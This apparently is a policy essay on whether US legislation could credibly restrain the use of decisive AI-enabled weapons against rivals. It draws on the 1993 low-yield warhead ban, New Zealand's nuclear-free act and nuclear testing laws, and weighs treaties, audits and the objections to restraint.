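In October 2025 Donald Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Vladimir Putin said Russia would respond in kind to any tests. A U.S. Senate bill, the *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025), would require Congress to approve a return to testing. The halt in testing seems to have held so far. *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Luckey, a weapons entrepreneur, was still urging the government to resume in November 2026.

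### Ten years without new low-yield warheads

The 1993 ban covered research as well as production. In a 1999 memorandum, the Energy Department's own general counsel concluded that it covered any action that could result in such a weapon, with four exceptions (Medalia 2003, *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*). It was unclear whether the department could even help the Pentagon study ways to destroy buried bunkers, so Congress expressly allowed that help in 2000. By 2003 the Bush administration was complaining of a "chilling effect" on weapons scientists, which suggests that the government could not easily ignore the ban.

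But the ban applied only to new weapons. The United States kept older bombs and cruise missiles with low-yield settings, as the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* (2018) notes, so other countries were never safe from a low-yield attack.

Congress then weakened the rule in two steps:

| From | What the Energy Department needed before engineering a new low-yield warhead |
|---|---|
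| 1993 | A law lifting the ban |
| 2003 | Specific authorization from Congress |
| 2018 | A specific request to Congress for money |

The 2018 law also authorized a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, according to notes in the U.S. Code, and the Pentagon confirmed in February 2020 that the navy had it. All of this was public, so foreign governments could follow it. When the administration requested the repeal in 2003, House Democrats warned that it would damage American credibility on arms control, according to Government Executive's *White House seeks repeal of ban on low-level nuke research* (2003). That September, the foreign ministers of seven countries, including Brazil, Egypt and New Zealand, expressed "deep concern" about justifications for new types of nuclear weapons.

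### Why New Zealand's law survived

In 1985 New Zealand's Labour government refused a visit by an American destroyer, the *Buchanan*, because the United States wouldn't say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand in 1986, but Parliament still passed the nuclear-free zone act the next year. Under the act, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it has no nuclear weapons aboard, and people who break the weapons ban can go to prison for up to ten years.

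New Zealand's parliament could repeal the act by a simple majority in its only chamber. The National Party had opposed the act, but promised before the 1990 election, which it won, to keep it. It left the act unchanged even after a committee it had appointed reported in 1992 that nuclear-powered ships were safe. In 2016 the United States sent another destroyer, the *Sampson*, after a National prime minister had approved the visit under the act.

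New Zealand's antinuclear act lasted because repealing it would have lost either party votes. New Zealanders saw it as protecting their own harbors and their independence from a powerful ally. American voters would have less reason to feel that way about a law that protects China. New Zealand also lost part of its alliance with the United States, but it had no nuclear weapons to give up.

### What a law on AI could borrow

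The condition in the 1985 ban is the strongest feature to copy. An AI law could deny money for any AI-enabled attack on another state's nuclear forces or command network, or any threat of one, unless Congress had first voted for it. A president would probably waive the ban as easily as Reagan did if the law required only a certification that an attack was necessary. So the exception should depend on what the other state does, name that state, and expire unless Congress renews it.

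Such a condition is harder to write for AI because outsiders have to be able to check whether it has been met. Other countries could track satellites and detect large underground explosions, but small nuclear explosions are already hard to detect. The NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in September to improve its ability to detect them (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the work to allegations that China is testing in secret. If the exception in an AI law depended on a secret cyberattack, everyone would have to take the president's word that one had happened.

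A rival state could monitor a ban on threats more easily than a ban on preparations, because a threat has to reach its target to work. If an official made a threat, the rival would know at once that the official had broken the law, even if it couldn't prove it to anyone else.

Congress's control of funding worked in 1985 and 1992 partly because each test needed its own budget and equipment. The United States would need two to three years to prepare a nuclear test, which gives other countries time to react regardless of the law. Using an existing AI system may require neither new money nor much preparation. Congress would therefore have to act while the government was still building the system, for instance by refusing to fund its connection to offensive weapons. The law should also cover every agency and contractor, since the White House staff who supplied the contras claimed that the Boland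 amendments didn't apply to them.

### Changes inside the government

Patell and Guest propose several smaller measures, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, especially to oversee secret weapons programs. But a later president could replace these officials, or they might change their minds once they had overwhelming power.

Rules on how the government uses AI could limit access to any model from which officials had removed safeguards, require audits of its use, and require public disclosure of changes to its governing document. Patell and Guest expect these rules to add only minor friction. Congress would have to put them in a statute to bind later administrations.

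For special access programs, the Pentagon could promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. It could also involve its top policy official, who helps oversee these programs, in talks with rivals. Neither step would bind the next administration. A law forbidding the Pentagon to withhold reports on such weapons from most members of the defense committees would last longer.

On war powers, Patell and Guest suggest making presidents consult Congress before using force, or giving Congress a more authoritative role. They would also replace the requirement of "timely" notice of covert action with a fixed deadline. Consultation would alert Congress to a planned attack, but Congress could stop the attack only if its consent were required. A consent requirement is less likely to pass, however, and they note that none of several recent reform bills became law.

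They warn that measures like these could alarm a rival by suggesting that new AI weapons are close. They think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, because a new reporting rule is only weak evidence of a decisive weapon. A numerical example shows when they would be wrong. Suppose a rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance of domination:

| | Chance of a decisive American advantage | Chance that the US would use it | Combined risk | Rival's choice |
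|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 50% | 36% | 18% | Waits |
| After a weak law | 90% | 24% | 22% | Attacks |
| After a strong law | 90% | 18% | 16% | Waits |

The weak law makes war more likely even though it makes the United States less aggressive. A law should be less alarming if it is passed early and covers all surprise attacks, not only those that use AI.

### What to add to the statute

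Other legal steps could repair some of a statute's weaknesses, but a president could get around each of them.

| Addition | Weakness it repairs | Cost in flexibility | How a president could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with the same limits | A statute creates no duty to the rival | Congress can't release the country from its duty to the rival | Withdraw from the treaty |
| Binding public declaration | The same, without needing the Senate | The country can't revoke it arbitrarily | Argue that circumstances have changed |
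| Accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice | The rival has no court to go to | Foreign judges could rule on military policy | End the consent, or ignore the ruling |
| Right for Americans to sue | Nobody may be able to enforce the law | Lawsuits could delay operations or expose secrets | Withhold the evidence as a state secret |
| Published compliance reports | The rival can't see whether the law is working | Reports could reveal capabilities | Control what the reports' authors can see |

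The treaty is probably the most useful addition, because a president who left it would still have to obey the statute. The statute would need to state the limits in full and shouldn't expire when the treaty does.

Congress could let officers or contractors sue if the government punished them for refusing to break the law. It could also authorize either chamber to sue and let judges examine secret evidence in private instead of dismissing the case.

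Compliance reports would be more believable if the Government Accountability Office wrote them, since the president can't dismiss its head. The 1992 nuclear testing law required classified and public versions of the president's reports, and an AI law could require both too. Auditors would still depend on the Pentagon to show them the right systems.

### The case against such a law

The most familiar objection to such a law is that it would restrain only one side. The Reagan administration complained that the Soviet Union had the world's only operational anti-satellite system, according to a space policy document kept by the Federation of American Scientists. If Congress bound the American military while China's leaders remained free to change their minds, the United States could end up weaker. Congress could meet this objection by making the ban depend on the rival's behavior, but only if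 the United States could see what the rival was doing.

A restraint law could also weaken deterrence. Supporters of the 2003 repeal argued that enemies would take a threat to use smaller warheads more seriously than a threat to use larger ones. Similarly, the possibility of an American AI attack might deter China from invading Taiwan, and China might invade if it expected Congress to hesitate. An exception for defending allies would reduce that danger, but presidents have already used the defense of an ally to justify striking first, as in Iran in 2025. I don't see any wording that would fully reassure China that the United States won't strike first and still leave it just as afraid to attack Taiwan.

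Some Americans would oppose any concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that restraint serves the United States, because a preventive war would be extremely costly even if the country won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win a nuclear war. But they acknowledge that rivals might use the threat of war to demand further commitments, some of them unreasonable.

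Repeal could be dangerous too. The Bush administration asked Congress to end the low-yield ban in March 2003, and the repeal became law that November. If a president made a similar request about an AI law, a rival that had relied on the law might see the months before repeal as its last chance to attack. That risk could deter a reckless president from seeking repeal, but it could also prevent a responsible one from correcting a badly written law.

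Inspections could reduce the fear of one-sided restraint. In October 2026, American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). The two countries could also back their promises with assets they would lose if they broke their word, or with weapons built to work only after an enemy attacks. Patell and Guest consider such weapons speculative, partly because each side would need to be sure that the other couldn't fool the sensors or secretly build weapons without the restriction.
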